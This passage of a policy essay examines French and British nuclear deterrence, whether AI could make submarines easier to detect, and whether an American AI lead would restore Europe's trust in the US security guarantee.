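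Neither Macron's speech nor the ministry's June 2026 brochure mentions AI. The brochure relies on the submarines' quietness and maintains that offence will always prevail over defence. It describes research on future defences to limit the risk of technological surprise, but does not discuss whether AI might make submarines easier to find. Britain and France have promised to limit automation in their own nuclear command, but that promise does not address protecting their forces against an adversary's AI.

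Forward deterrence may still offer some unintended protection. Aircraft at allied bases would give France another way to retaliate if its submarine failed. Better satellite surveillance might reveal those aircraft too, but to destroy them an attacker would have to strike several countries at about the same time. France has kept both submarines and aircraft since it gave up its land-based missiles in the 1990s. Britain relies on submarines alone, although it has decided to buy American F-35A fighters that can carry American nuclear bombs for NATO.

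### Doubts without American weakness

European confidence in the American guarantee fell while the United States remained the world's strongest military power and kept thousands of nuclear warheads. Van Hooft concludes that allies care more about American political commitment than about the balance of warheads. This suggests that a guarantor can lose the will to defend its allies, or its interest in doing so, without becoming weaker. If so, a decisive AI lead would not automatically restore the guarantee. The United States could become much better able to defend Europe and still consider it less important, or demand territory from an ally.

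But American power has declined relative to China's in some respects. China has more than doubled its strategic arsenal in recent years and built much stronger conventional forces, and the United States now has to prepare for two major nuclear rivals. Washington ranks Europe third partly because it doesn't have enough forces for both. If AI made weapons and intelligence cheap, Washington would have less need to choose between Europe and Asia, and would lose some of its reasons for reducing its role in Europe.

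The evidence also covers less than two years and is hard to separate from the conduct of one president. Another administration might repair some of the damage, although van Hooft traces European uncertainty back about a decade, to when successive presidents began shifting attention to Asia. European governments still act as if American protection has some value. They have asked for French exercises and bought more weapons, but they remain in NATO, and Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands still train to deliver American nuclear bombs.
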